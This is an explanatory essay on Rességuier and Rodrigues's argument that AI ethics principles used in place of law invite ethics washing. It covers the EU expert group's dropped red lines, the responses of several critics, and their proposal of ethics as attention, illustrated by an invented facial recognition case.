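# "AI ethics should not remain toothless": Rességuier and Rodrigues on ethics and law

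## AI ethics principles and the charge of ethics washing

*AI ethics should not remain toothless!* (2020) is an article by Anaïs Rességuier and Rowena Rodrigues in the journal *Big Data & Society*. In AI ethics, philosophers, lawyers, companies and governments work out how people ought to build and use artificial intelligence. By 2020 the field had produced many published lists of principles, such as transparency, fairness and responsibility, for AI developers to respect. Rességuier and Rodrigues argued that ethics in this form achieves little, and that using it as a substitute for law invites abuse, above all by industry. But they also wrote that ethics has "powerful teeth" and that the field was barely using them.

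Pär Segerdahl, who edits a research ethics blog at Uppsala University, thought the complaint about industry was less serious than the one about a "law conception of ethics", which treats ethics as a soft kind of legislation. In his summary, this conception does not help people think clearly about situations nobody has faced before.

Rességuier and Rodrigues both worked on SIENNA, an EU-funded project on the ethics of AI, human genomics and human enhancement. The project consulted hundreds of stakeholders and surveyed some 11,000 people in 11 countries, according to CORDIS's *Placing ethics at the heart of emerging technologies*. The Berkman Klein Center (2021) at Harvard, an associate partner, lists Uppsala University and the authors' employer, Trilateral Research, among the other members. SIENNA also drew up ethics guidelines, the kind of document that Rességuier and Rodrigues were criticising.

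### Ethics, law and the rules in between

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. A law against sex discrimination binds the employers who buy the software, and a woman ranked lower because of her sex can go to court. Soft law is worded like a rule but is not binding. An international body might recommend that employers test ranking software for bias every year, and an employer who ignores the recommendation faces no penalty. Self-regulation means rules that a company or industry sets and polices for itself. The software company might promise on its website to run the yearly test, but it could drop the promise if the test became expensive.

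Ethics is broader than law, soft law and self-regulation. It includes the question of whether anyone should use software to rank applicants at all, and a critic can put that question to a company that obeys every law and keeps every promise. Most AI ethics principles, despite their name, are soft law or self-regulation.

Rességuier, in *The need for an interdisciplinary approach to AI research* (2023), dated the boom in AI ethics guidelines from 2015. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, in *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines* (2019), found 84 documents, 88% of which had come out after 2016. Companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18. The United States and the United Kingdom together accounted for 34, and no African or South American country had produced one independently of an international body. Twenty-four of the documents addressed people within the issuer's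 own sphere, such as its employees.

Jobin and colleagues then sorted the contents into eleven values. Transparency appeared in 73 of the 84 documents, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. Only those five appeared in more than half of the documents, and none appeared in all 84. Solidarity appeared in the fewest, with six.

This apparent consensus is thin. Jobin and colleagues found that issuers disagreed about what each principle meant, why it mattered, what and whom it covered, and how to put it into practice. Few issuers defined responsibility. Some assigned it to developers, others to "institutions" or "industry", and they disagreed on whether an AI system could itself be accountable. On transparency, data protection offices and non-profit organisations were the main proponents of audits, while companies mostly suggested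 technical solutions. Some of the demands also conflict. Larger and more diverse datasets may reduce bias, for example, but collecting them is hard to reconcile with giving people more control over their data. The documents also left unclear who should enforce the principles.

### Ethics washing and ethics shopping

Ethics washing means using the language or institutions of ethics to look responsible, and often to delay or avoid binding rules. Ethics shopping means choosing the least restrictive of many ethical frameworks. In 2018, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, used "ethics shopping" in a more geographical sense. It feared that developers would move their work to regions with lower ethical standards.

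The origin of "ethics washing" is not settled. The subtitle of Wagner's (2018) essay *Ethics as an escape from regulation* includes "ethics-washing", with a footnote to a talk that Chris Marsden gave in Cambridge on 29 May 2018. Wagner does not say that Marsden invented the word, so an earlier use may well exist. You On AI's *Ethics Washing*, an unsigned web entry, credits the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger and says he drew the term from his time on a European expert group. That account does not fit the dates, because the group first met a month after Marsden's talk.

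In slides for the European Parliament in March 2019, Metzinger gave the term a sharper definition: organising and cultivating ethical debates in order to delay, avoid, deter or replace regulation. A critic who makes this charge has to show that purpose, and a weak set of principles is not enough to show it. The term has since been used more loosely. In March 2026 the Oxford philosopher Edward Harcourt, in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, used it for seeming to take a worry about AI seriously and then dismissing it with a meaningless seal of approval.

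Wagner's own complaint was that "ethics" had become the new name for industry self-regulation. He gives the example of a conference panel where a member of the ethics team at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, repeatedly stressed how ethically the company behaved. DeepMind had received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis, and in Wagner's account she blamed the British government for this. This single anecdote from a critic gives little indication of how common such behaviour was, but it shows that Wagner objected to a company presenting itself as ethical while disclaiming responsibility for a breach of the law.

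He had a similar objection to the European Commission's plan to build ethics guidelines on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. People can already claim those rights, so he asked why not simply implement them. Restating them as voluntary ethics turns them into what he called "potential fundamental rights", and people have no legal recourse when a company violates a potential right.

Wagner did not want to abandon ethical frameworks, though. He wanted a way to tell serious ones ("thick", in his vocabulary) from "thin" ones, and proposed six minimum criteria:

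1. All relevant stakeholders take part, early and regularly.
2. There is a mechanism for independent outside oversight, which need not be public.
3. The procedure for making decisions is transparent, including the reasons for them.
4. The list of standards is stable and not arbitrary, and its authors can justify choosing some values over others.
5. Ethics does not take the place of fundamental rights or human rights.
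6. The authors state clearly how their commitments relate to existing law, and what happens when the two conflict.

Apart from respect for rights, Wagner's six criteria do not specify which values a framework should contain. That seems right given what Jobin and colleagues found a year later, since nearly everyone would pass a test based on values. In Wagner's judgement, neither DeepMind's efforts nor the Commission's planned guidelines met many of the criteria, whereas the EU's data protection law came close to the thick approach.

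### The European Commission's expert group

In June 2018 the European Commission set up a High-Level Expert Group on AI with 52 members, and asked it for ethics guidelines within nine months and for recommendations on policy and investment soon after. The guidelines, which Wagner had criticised in advance, became the best-known case of alleged ethics washing. Rességuier and Rodrigues later listed them first among their examples of ethics by principle in *Ethics as attention to context* (2021).

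Metzinger, who was a member of the group, counted 23 people from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society. He noted that only four were philosophers. In *No red lines*, the journalists Chris Klöver and Fanta included the lobbying associations and counted 26 industry representatives, half of the group.

Metzinger said that he and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, were responsible for drafting "red lines", things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. After several workshops, their list included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated facial identification, and AI systems that conceal what they are.

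The AI HLEG weakened its list of red lines in stages. According to the law firm Freshfields, an early leaked draft still had a section of red lines, with applications that "should not happen on EU-territory". In the draft published in December 2018, the same subjects appeared as "critical concerns", and the members admitted that they had not agreed how far these were concerns. They now added that autonomous weapons might reduce collateral damage. For scoring within a limited area of life, they asked for transparency and, ideally, a way to opt out, although elsewhere they still wrote that governments should never score citizens systematically. The final version of 8 April 2019 no longer included "red lines" or "non-negotiable".

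Metzinger and Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC both blamed the industry members for the removal of the prohibitions. Pachl singled out Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the technology industry association Digitaleurope, who declined to comment to Klöver and Fanta. The successive drafts confirm that the prohibitions were removed, but the account of who removed them comes from people who lost the argument over keeping them.

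Nathalie Smuha, who had coordinated the group at the Commission, gave a different account in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019). She wrote that the group adopted its text by consensus, so no camp could impose its views. Every member had the right to file a written dissent, but nobody did, including Metzinger. She added that on some of the most controversial points, members did not divide between industry and everyone else. Klöver and Fanta's own reporting supports her, since it describes how a section on long-term risks, such as artificial consciousness, was reduced to a footnote after two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to leave over it. One of the two people who drafted the red lines came from a company.

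I think her point about consensus is weaker than it looks, because a consensus rule stops a faction from forcing words into a text but helps a faction that wants words taken out.

A prohibition is the kind of sentence that someone will want removed. The group could have voted if consensus had failed, but industry members held half the seats and could have denied the red lines a majority by voting together.

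The final text did set some limits. Smuha quotes passages in which the group called certain rights, such as human dignity, absolute and said that development should not proceed where no ethically acceptable trade-off exists. Metzinger acknowledged this in his slides. But the text no longer listed the applications to which the limit applied, so developers decide for themselves whether a case falls under it.

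In a newspaper commentary, excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, Metzinger described the guidelines as "a compromise of which I am not proud" and as "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague", but also as the best in the world on the subject. Häggström (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, also quotes him as finding the legal anchoring in European values excellent and the choice of abstract principles at least acceptable. He thought the parts on long-term risks, concrete applications and case studies had lost their substance.

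Metzinger also dismissed the guiding idea of "trustworthy AI" as conceptual nonsense, arguing that only people can be trustworthy, and saw it as a plan for developing future markets. The Commission was fairly open about the commercial motive. Its Vice President Andrus Ansip, quoted in *EU unveils ethics guidelines for artificial intelligence* (2019), said that ethical AI could become a "competitive advantage for Europe". Metzinger later warmed to that idea, telling the German magazine Forschung & Lehre (2021) that the basic European idea was exactly right.

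Industry saw the outcome differently. In DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019), Bonefeld-Dahl called the result a breakthrough because such a diverse group had produced it. She wanted companies and public bodies to try out the guidelines in practice before anyone finalised them, to avoid "unforeseen consequences of policy making". The Center for Data Innovation (2019) had complained about the draft's negative tone, which it feared would put European students off careers in AI. Both arguments are defensible and may be sincere, but a long trial period also suits a company that wants regulation to come later, and outsiders can't easily tell the two motives apart.

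The evidence on whether the guidelines delayed legislation is mixed. Klöver and Fanta reported that the group suspended its discussion of legislation in November 2018 because it feared it would not finish the guidelines in time. Yet in June 2019, less than three months after publishing them, the group asked the Commission to explore binding rules for the critical concerns, and to consider mandatory audits and advance oversight for systems with a significant impact on people's lives. The industry association Eurosmart reported that a leaked version of these recommendations again referred to defining "red lines". The EU later passed the AI Act, but the guidelines themselves stayed voluntary. The European Commission records that in July 2020 the group turned them into a checklist that developers use to assess their own systems.

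## The argument against using ethical principles in place of law

The phrase "law conception of ethics" comes from the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. *AI ethics should not remain toothless!* cites her paper "Modern Moral Philosophy" (1958). People who say that someone "morally ought" to keep a promise talk as though a law required it. Anscombe wrote that Jews, Christians and Stoics believed in a divine law that did require such things. Most modern philosophers no longer believed in a divine lawgiver but still used the vocabulary. She compared this to a society that has abolished and forgotten its criminal courts but still calls people criminals. She proposed dropping the special moral "ought" and asking instead whether an act was, for example, unjust or untruthful, as Aristotle had done without relying on a lawgiver.

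Rességuier and Rodrigues use the phrase for a more practical problem. In their 2021 restatement, they describe most AI ethics as a softer "replica" of law. They mean documents such as the OECD's recommendation on AI or Google's AI principles, which tell developers what to do but which no court or regulator enforces. As with Anscombe's "ought", the remedy is either to bring in an authority or to stop writing as though there were one. Rességuier and Rodrigues want some of each, with law setting the binding rules and ethicists doing a different kind of work, which they later called ethics as attention.

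### The argument in four steps

This reconstruction is based on the abstract of the 2020 article and later restatements by Rességuier and Rodrigues, with one step filled in from another scholar's account. Rességuier and Rodrigues did not divide the argument into these steps themselves.

1. AI ethics consists mainly of prescriptive principles modelled on law. Rességuier and Rodrigues wrote this in 2021, referring back to their earlier article.
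2. These principles lack law's means of enforcement. Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, credits the 2020 article with the point that ethical frameworks can set ideals but cannot make anyone comply.
3. Companies that want to avoid hard limits therefore prefer principles to legislation. This is again from 2021: law may draw lines that restrict innovation, while principles leave room for manoeuvre.
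4. Principles offered in law's place invite misuse and weaken regulation. The authors warned of misuse in the 2020 abstract, and in 2021 they described ethics in this role as "a weaker form of regulation".

The conclusion applies only to principles used in place of law. It does not apply to a company that obeys a strict statute and also publishes principles. The steps of the argument need different kinds of evidence because the first two describe documents, the third is about motives, and the fourth is about effects.

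### Why principles work better in medicine

People use AI principles somewhat like law, but the wording of these principles is not obviously modelled on it. They may be closest to medical ethics, where principlism works from four principles: autonomy, beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence and justice. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, points out how similar the European expert group's four are: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. A sentence such as "AI should be socially beneficial" also does not read much like a statute, which would define its terms and usually attach a consequence.

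Mittelstadt doubted that principles could do for AI what they have done for medicine, because medicine has four things that AI development lacks.

The first difference between medicine and AI development is that medicine has a common aim. Doctors and patients both want the patient to get better, and doctors have a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first. AI developers have no equivalent of a patient. Their companies owe that kind of duty to shareholders, and a developer who puts the public first may suffer for it personally.

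Medicine also has a long professional history, some of it terrible. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed the Nazi experiments on prisoners, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left Black men's syphilis untreated. The American Medical Association's first code, published in 1847, was paternalistic, but the association has since revised it into a highly detailed document that gives much more weight to patients' autonomy. The codes of the main computing associations are short and theoretical by comparison.

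Medicine also has methods for turning principles into practice. Doctors seldom reason directly from the four principles. They follow policies and precedents that hospitals, review committees and professional boards have developed over decades. For AI, someone still has to translate "fairness" into a design requirement, and Mittelstadt argues that each stage of that translation needs its own justification.

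Finally, medicine holds its practitioners to account. Corrêa, De Oliveira and Massmann (2022) point out in *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* that a doctor can lose the licence to practise, while programmers in most places don't need one, and their professional associations cannot stop anyone from writing software.

All this supports the claim that AI principles lack enforcement, but it fits less well with the idea that principles themselves are the problem. In Mittelstadt's account, principles strongly influence doctors because licensing boards, committees and courts back them. If so, AI ethics lacks institutions, and a better kind of ethics would not supply them. Rességuier and Rodrigues draw a different lesson from the same history, describing how principles dominated bioethics until critics found the approach too abstract and too inattentive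 to particular cases. Both accounts can be true, since a principle backed by a licensing board can restrain a doctor and still be a poor guide to an unusual case.

### Are guidelines useless?

Luke Munn, a researcher at Western Sydney University, went further than Rességuier and Rodrigues. He called AI principles meaningless, isolated and toothless, and argued that they are useless, and even dangerous, because they draw money and people away from work that might do more good.

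Munn called the principles "meaningless" because their key terms can cover almost anything. One declaration asks AI to promote the well-being of "all sentient creatures", yet computing that benefits people also adds to the carbon emissions that harm other animals. The oil and gas industry promotes its use of AI as a contribution to sustainability. Munn argued that a company need not even go ethics shopping, because it can define "justice" or "beneficence" to suit a product it has already designed. The principles are isolated because ethics gets little attention in the AI industry and in the degrees that train its engineers. His example of toothlessness is the outside council that Google announced in 2019 to review its AI work. The council would have had no power to veto a project.

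The philosopher Björn Lundgren's *In defense of ethical guidelines* (2023) replied to Munn point by point. Lundgren agreed that high-level principles alone give too little guidance but thought Munn had picked bad examples. Some guidelines are much more specific. One set he cites has more than 70 requirements under its seven principles, including one on trade-offs between accuracy and explainability. It suggests accuracy may matter more in healthcare, while explanations are crucial in policing because officers must justify their actions.

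Lundgren also defended some vagueness in guidelines. Suppose one group defaults on loans more often than another, and no model predicts defaults perfectly. Two sensible measures of fairness then conflict, because if a given score indicates the same risk in both groups, the model's error rates will differ between them. A guideline cannot require both measures, but it can name fairness as the general value and require developers to choose a measure and disclose it.

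This is a good answer to the charge that principles are meaningless, but it leaves the choice with the developer, which was Munn's worry. Lundgren replies that customers who dislike the choice can go elsewhere, although he concedes that this works poorly where products are similar. It works even less well for people who are not customers, such as job applicants, who can't choose the software an employer uses to rank them. Some of the requirements are also hard to check. Lundgren wants non-experts to be able to tell whether a developer has met a requirement, but the set he relies on, which he co-wrote, asks companies to establish a culture that "strongly promotes ethical behavior".

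Lundgren agreed that guidelines alone are toothless but denied that this counts against them, because enforcement can come from elsewhere. Legislators can leave room in a statute for guidelines to fill, standards bodies can turn guidelines into technical standards, and a company can make a public commitment that it is liable for breaking. He also mentioned the CE mark, which manufacturers put on products to certify that they meet European requirements, such as those on health and safety. Companies often certify themselves, and Lundgren took this as evidence that enforcement can rely partly on good actors in the market.

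The CE mark better supports the other side. Companies certify their own products, but EU law requires the mark on certain products, and national authorities can take a falsely marked product off the market.

Lundgren's defence rebuts the charge that guidelines are "useless". It does little to weaken Rességuier and Rodrigues's argument, because they objected to using guidelines in place of law, and most of his remedies involve law. The two sides were never far apart in practice. Rességuier and Lundgren co-wrote, with three others, an ethical framework for AI and robotics that SIENNA produced in 2020.

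### Ethics before and after the law

In 2018 Luciano Floridi, the philosopher who had sat on the Commission's expert group, explained more precisely where voluntary ethics belongs by distinguishing hard ethics from soft ethics. People use hard ethics to make or challenge law, and it may require them to break it. His example is Rosa Parks, who refused to give up her bus seat to a white passenger. Soft ethics covers what more a person or company ought to do after complying with the law. An employer who pays staff above the legal minimum is practising it. Soft ethics is different from soft law, which is a kind of rule.

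Floridi considered soft ethics suitable only where the law is already morally sound, which he thought was the case for digital matters in the European Union. In his view, it would be a mistake to rely on it in China or Russia, or in the United States on net neutrality, where people first need to change the rules. He also ruled out using soft ethics to get round existing norms.

So soft ethics does not justify the practice that Rességuier and Rodrigues criticized. It does show how principles could guide companies to do more than the law requires, once a law exists. For example, *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring*, a 2021 article on the EU's proposed AI Act, suggests that companies could commission voluntary ethics audits that test more than the Act demands. In 2018, however, much of what the published principles covered was not subject to any AI law. Floridi later made it less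 clear that soft ethics depends on an existing law when he wrote in *The End of an Era* (2021) that it also has a role where legislation is "absent". A company that faces no law can then describe any promise as going beyond the law.

The same essay is useful evidence on motives because Floridi had often argued for self-regulation and was now giving it up. He recalled meetings in Brussels, from about 2004 on, at which Facebook pressed for codes of conduct instead of legislation, for example to keep children under 13 off its platform. This supports the claim that companies prefer soft rules, but he remembered that some legislators and civil servants at those meetings favoured self-regulation too. There were respectable reasons to prefer a code, which is quicker to write than a law and easier to update.

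In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, which she expanded for the journal issue *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021), legal scholar Elettra Bietti cites a report by Linnet Taylor and Lina Dencik that corporate members of the expert group insisted "the word 'red lines' cannot be in this document". Bietti does not say who heard this, so the report may be no more independent than Metzinger's account.

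Whether principles weaken regulation is harder to establish. Mittelstadt described how companies' public commitments to high-level principles could give policymakers a reason not to pursue new rules. Floridi concluded that self-regulation had failed and that law should replace it, "the sooner, the better", but he also described the opposite effect, crediting the expert group, including its industry members, with providing the ethical framework for the AI Act. He was defending his own group, but Corrêa and colleagues point to a similar sequence in bioethics, where long debates over questions such as human cloning ended in legislation. Mittelstadt, too, would count principles as a success if they led to a binding framework. The same document can become the basis for a law or an excuse for not having one, and neither Mittelstadt nor Floridi tried to measure which happens more often.

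### Can ethics and law be separated?

Bietti (2020) accepts that companies misuse ethics, but in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* she objects to critics who dismiss ethics and moral philosophy because companies have made a show of them. She calls this habit "ethics bashing". Philip Alston, a human rights expert, joked at a 2018 conference that he wanted to "strangle ethics". In the expanded version of the paper, Bietti also criticises Paul Nemitz, an official in the European Commission's justice department, for drawing too sharp a line between ethics and law.

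Nemitz (2018), in *Constitutional democracy and technology in the age of artificial intelligence*, had asked which AI problems society could leave to ethics "safely and with good conscience", and which needed enforceable rules from a democratic process. His case for law began with the power of Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Apple and Amazon. These companies had the money to influence politics and research, controlled much of the infrastructure of public debate, held detailed profiles of the public, and dominated AI development. Nemitz thought Silicon Valley habitually treated law as an obstacle, and cited Google's conflict with copyright law over its book-scanning project. According to Munn, Nemitz regarded the industry's focus on ethics as a genius move because it postponed legislation.

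Bietti replies that Nemitz's question relies on legal positivism, the view that what the law is does not depend on whether it is morally good. She prefers the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's view that nobody can interpret law without moral and political commitments. For example, an employer's software might rank applicants with career breaks lower, and most of those applicants might be women. A judge applying a statute against sex discrimination may have to decide whether the employer's reason for the ranking is good enough, which is partly a moral question. Bietti would therefore say that ethics, properly understood, requires effective laws and outside checks on companies, rather than that law is superior to ethics.

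Dworkin may well be right about judges, but it still makes sense to ask, as Nemitz did, which problems need legal enforcement. However much morality the law contains, courts enforce statutes and usually do not enforce a company's published principles. A positivist can also accept that legislators act for moral reasons. Nemitz's own proposal was not morally neutral, since he wanted developers to build human rights and democracy into AI from the start. Bietti's objection applies more to how he phrased the choice than to what he proposed. Other scholars still distinguish law from ethics as he did. *High-reward, high-risk technologies*, a 2025 article on AI in healthcare, treats them as two separate sources of norms, with law binding and backed by sanctions, and ethics voluntary and reflective.

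Rességuier and Rodrigues are even further from ethics bashing, since they complain that AI ethics makes too little use of ethics. They do ask a question close to Nemitz's, but asking it does not belittle ethics. In 2021 they told ethicists to work out when self-regulation could and could not be effective, and cited a warning from the campaign group Access Now that an ethics-based approach to facial recognition would leave people with "little to no recourse".

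Bietti's point about interpretation raises a different problem for Rességuier and Rodrigues, who blame the imitation of law for making AI ethics abstract. Judges spend much of their time on the details of particular situations, and if Dworkin is right, they use moral judgement when they do. An ethics that really imitated law would have cases and precedents as well as commands, but the guidelines copied at most the part of law found in statutes.

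On corporate ethics, Bietti agrees with the people she criticises. She argues that in-house ethicists can do little for society while the company decides what they may work on and whether to listen to them. In her account, IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition in June 2020 because of political pressure after the killing of George Floyd, not because of its internal ethics process. Even useful ethics work can mislead the public. Facebook's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions about what users may post, and Bietti fears that the attention it attracts leaves Facebook free to run its News Feed algorithms as it likes. If she is right, principles can weaken regulation because people stop asking for more, even if no legislator consciously substitutes principles for law.

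### Law as part of the problem

The argument so far depends on the assumption that law would do better. Salomé Viljoen, a legal scholar then at Columbia, questions this in the same journal issue. In response to the common criticism that the technology industry needs regulation, not ethics, she argues that companies can capture law too, and that the industry's harms did not arise from an absence of law. For example, contract law lets Uber impose harsh terms on drivers as independent contractors, and companies use trade secrecy to shield valuable data from scrutiny.

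Her examples also complicate the claim that companies prefer principles to legislation. Amazon increased its political donations in Virginia tenfold over four years, and the state then passed a privacy bill that Amazon had drafted. In Washington State, its lobbyists negotiated wording in a 2017 biometric data law that left the company's services almost unaffected. Microsoft, facing calls to ban facial recognition, endorsed a federal bill to regulate it. It would be more accurate to say that companies resist hard limits on what they do and will accept either ethical principles or laws that do not impose such limits.

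Obeying the law can also improve a company's reputation without changing its business. In 2017, amid several scandals, Uber hired the former US Attorney General Eric Holder to investigate its workplace culture. It replaced its chief executive and promised a culture of compliance. Uber had to deal with sexual harassment because it was illegal, but it didn't change how it paid its drivers, which was mostly legal.

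Viljoen chose these cases to make her point, and she writes mainly about the United States, where courts have unusual power over policy. She still thinks law is one of the main ways for a democracy to enforce what its citizens want, provided they fight over what goes into it, and she is not arguing for a return to voluntary principles. Her objection means Rességuier and Rodrigues's argument needs a further premise, that the law replacing the principles must contain the limits the principles left out. A statute without those limits could be worse than a set of principles in one respect, because it lets a company defend its conduct as lawful, which is more persuasive than calling it ethical.

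## Ethics as a continuing practice of attention and criticism

Rességuier and Rodrigues want an ethics that, in Segerdahl's summary, "constantly renews our ability to see the new". This is what they mean by the teeth of ethics, whereas people who call a code of ethics toothless usually mean that nobody can enforce it. AI keeps producing situations that the writers of existing rules did not anticipate, such as new ways for governments and companies to monitor people. Before anyone can write a good rule for such a situation, someone has to notice what is at stake and question the norms that everyone else takes for granted. The 2020 article calls for close work with social scientists to do this. Segerdahl agreed and added that ethicists must also question the methods and concepts of their own discipline.

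### Attention to particular situations

In 2021 Rességuier and Rodrigues developed this idea as "ethics as attention". They draw mainly on the ethics of care, a feminist approach that began in the 1980s with the American psychologist Carol Gilligan. Her best-known example concerns a man who cannot afford a drug to save his wife's life. When an interviewer asked whether he should steal it, an eleven-year-old boy reasoned that a life is worth more than property. A girl of the same age wanted to know whether the man could borrow the money, and what would happen to his wife if he went to prison. The standard scale of moral development rated the boy's answer higher. Gilligan thought the scale was flawed because it counted the girl's interest in the people and their circumstances as a failure to reason.

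Rességuier and Rodrigues argue that principles are abstract by design, because a philosopher looking for a principle that applies to everyone has to leave out who people are and where they stand in society. They cite John Rawls, who asked people to choose principles of justice behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own race, sex or wealth. The criticism is a little unfair to Rawls. He wanted to stop people from favouring themselves, and he lifted the veil in stages as they moved from choosing principles to making laws and judging cases. The criticism fits AI guidelines better, since many of them stop at choosing principles.

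They think abstraction hides two things in particular in AI. The first is the physical side of the technology. "The cloud" consists of data centres that consume huge amounts of energy, and people around the world label and check training data for very low pay through platforms such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk. A company could be open with its users and treat them all fairly without thinking about those workers.

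Abstraction also hides differences in power. The people who design AI systems and write guidelines for them are rarely the people who suffer most from them. In *Data Feminism* (2020), Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein describe the result as a "privilege hazard", in which well-educated people in respected positions are badly placed to notice oppression. Rességuier and Rodrigues therefore want ethicists to examine both how developers made a system and where others will use it. White men are over-represented in health data, for example, so a system that learns from these data may serve women and non-white patients poorly.

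If so much depends on the situation, a guideline written in advance cannot settle what to do in it. Rességuier and Rodrigues accept this and think guidance should instead help people make such judgements themselves. They call this ability normative capacity, a term from the French philosopher and historian of medicine Georges Canguilhem, who thought a healthy organism could set itself new norms when its surroundings changed. A developer with normative capacity can follow a norm, but can also see when it no longer suits the case and propose another. *Quelle éthique pour quelle IA ?* (2024) compares particular systems of rules to the still frames of a film, and the human power to create, judge and change them to the film itself.

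This approach also makes ethicists less patronising. Someone from a large technology company warned the SIENNA project about ethicists who arrive on a "high horse" and tell engineers what to do. Rességuier and Rodrigues cite a survey in which 79% of technology workers thought it important to consider the consequences of new technologies for society, and 81% of those working in AI wanted more opportunities to assess them. Such statements are easy to agree with, but the answers suggest that a lack of opportunity to act holds many developers back more than a lack of concern.

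The paper's recommendations follow from this view of ethics. Companies should include social scientists in AI projects and listen to the communities that a system will affect. They should assess the system's social, environmental and human rights impacts before, during and after its release. Governments and companies should protect whistleblowers and union members, such as the Google employees who protested against Project Maven, the company's work for the US military's drone programme. Developers should consider not building a system at all if its problems are severe and hard to mitigate.

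Rességuier and Rodrigues's complaint about principles also applies to some of this advice. "Be wary of the AI hype" is no easier to apply than "be fair". They also ask policymakers to "require/encourage/mandate" impact assessments, which leaves it unclear whether a company may refuse. Protecting whistleblowers almost certainly requires a law, because an employer's promise not to retaliate is least reliable when the complaint is about the employer.

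### A facial recognition system

Rességuier and Rodrigues cite *Gender Shades*, a study of face-analysis software that worked best on white men and worst on Black women. Suppose a company wants to sell a city's police a facial recognition system with a similar pattern of errors. The police will use it to compare faces on street cameras with a list of wanted people. In this invented example, the system wrongly matches 1 in 1,000 white men and 1 in 100 Black women to someone on the list.

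Under a fairness principle, the company ought to close this gap. Its engineers collect more photographs of Black women, retrain the system and bring the error rate down to 1 in 1,000 for everyone. This is worth doing, because a Black woman who walks past a camera is now a tenth as likely to be mistaken for a suspect.

If a law bans the police from using facial recognition in public places, the software's error rate no longer matters, and a court can stop a police force that breaks the law. But the ban covers only what legislators wrote into it, so it would not stop a supermarket from using the same software to look for suspected shoplifters.

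Ethics as attention starts with who will use the system and on whom. If the police put most of their cameras in mostly Black neighbourhoods, the system might scan 10,000 Black women a day and 1,000 white men. Even if it wrongly matched one in 1,000 people in both groups, it would produce about ten false matches a day among the Black women and one among the white men. Testing the software would not reveal this inequality, because it comes from where the cameras are. Rességuier and Rodrigues also want anyone who handles criminal data, such as the list of wanted people, to remember the injustices that helped to produce it. *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (2026) adds the question of what anyone can legitimately infer from such data, which here means whether a match is a good enough reason to stop someone.

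In a similar example, Bietti argues that correcting a biased algorithm is not enough if the police can then use it where it might do Black people irreparable harm. The right conclusion may be that the police, or society at large, should not use it.

A defender of principles could reply that fairness, properly understood, already covers where cameras are placed. That is true, and it shows that attention depends on principles. The ten false matches trouble only someone who already believes that the police should treat people equally. Attention gives that person a reason to look beyond the software for the facts that matter. Rességuier and Rodrigues would probably agree, since they offer attention as a complement to principles.

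There is some evidence that people find it easier to agree about cases than about principles. In *AI Ethics, Ethics Washing, and the Need to Politicize Data Ethics*, Van Maanen (2022) recalls that the philosophers Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin served on an American commission on research with human subjects in the 1970s. Its members came from very different backgrounds but could usually agree on what to do about a specific issue. They began to disagree when they discussed the moral reasoning behind their conclusions. Jonsen and Toulmin later defended casuistry, the old practice of reasoning from case to case.

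In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal accused the casuists of losing sight of their moral beliefs as they went into ever finer detail. A company's ethics team could do the same by finding in every case some special circumstance that permits the sale, which would be harder under a flat ban.

### Requirements and reflection

Rességuier's later work gives ethics some of the firmness of law. In *Power and inequalities*, a 2023 book chapter, she called for ethics within institutions that can make people comply. In a talk the same month, she divided ethics into norms and an "ongoing process of attention & reflection". People produce and change norms through reflection, and the norms structure that reflection. She argued that AI ethics confuses the two and so weakens both, leaving norms that are easy to manipulate and reflection that is superficial and does not address power relations.

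Rességuier (2024), in *Research ethics frameworks for artificial intelligence*, applied this model to research ethics committees. Researchers would have to meet requirements or risk losing their funding, as they already do under Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. The requirements could include red lines to prevent harms such as mass surveillance. Researchers would also write a statement about how their project might affect society and discuss it with an expert at several stages. Rességuier and Ufert (2024), in *AI research ethics is in its infancy*, proposed borrowing some of the requirements from the EU's AI Act, although the draft they worked from did not apply to scientific research.

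Research ethics committees have traditionally focused on study participants, often in a single check at the start. Rességuier wanted them to consider everyone a finished system might affect and to follow a project throughout. She also wanted companies to adopt this kind of review.

She called the enforced part "soft law", which is surprising, since she had criticised AI ethics for being a softer version of law. The later model completes the 2020 argument about ethics washing. Rességuier and Rodrigues had objected to unenforced principles in place of law, whereas in the later model a funder enforces the requirements and takes some of them from legislation. In 2021 they had also recommended ethics committees for companies.

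Rességuier later revised her view of the nature of ethics. In 2021 she and Rodrigues promoted a form of ethics that was not "prescriptive or imperative", but by 2024 she was treating prescriptions as half of what ethics needs. She had also begun to use "toothless" in its everyday sense, tracing the criticism to "the absence of enforcement mechanisms".

"Soft law" is also a misleading name for these requirements. When a funder can withdraw a grant from researchers who don't meet them, they are conditions of a contract, although they bind only people who want the money.

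Some universities are moving towards more continuous review. Kerasidou, Melham and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics Review of AI research*, describe a half-day workshop at the University of Oxford in March 2024. Participants suggested periodic reviews, because the best AI technique for a study may change between the study's approval and its start. They thought the established principles of research ethics still applied to AI, and some worried that committees would be too strict with any project that used it. The paper reports what people at one university thought, and does not show whether periodic review would change what researchers build.

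### Can attention bind an unwilling company?

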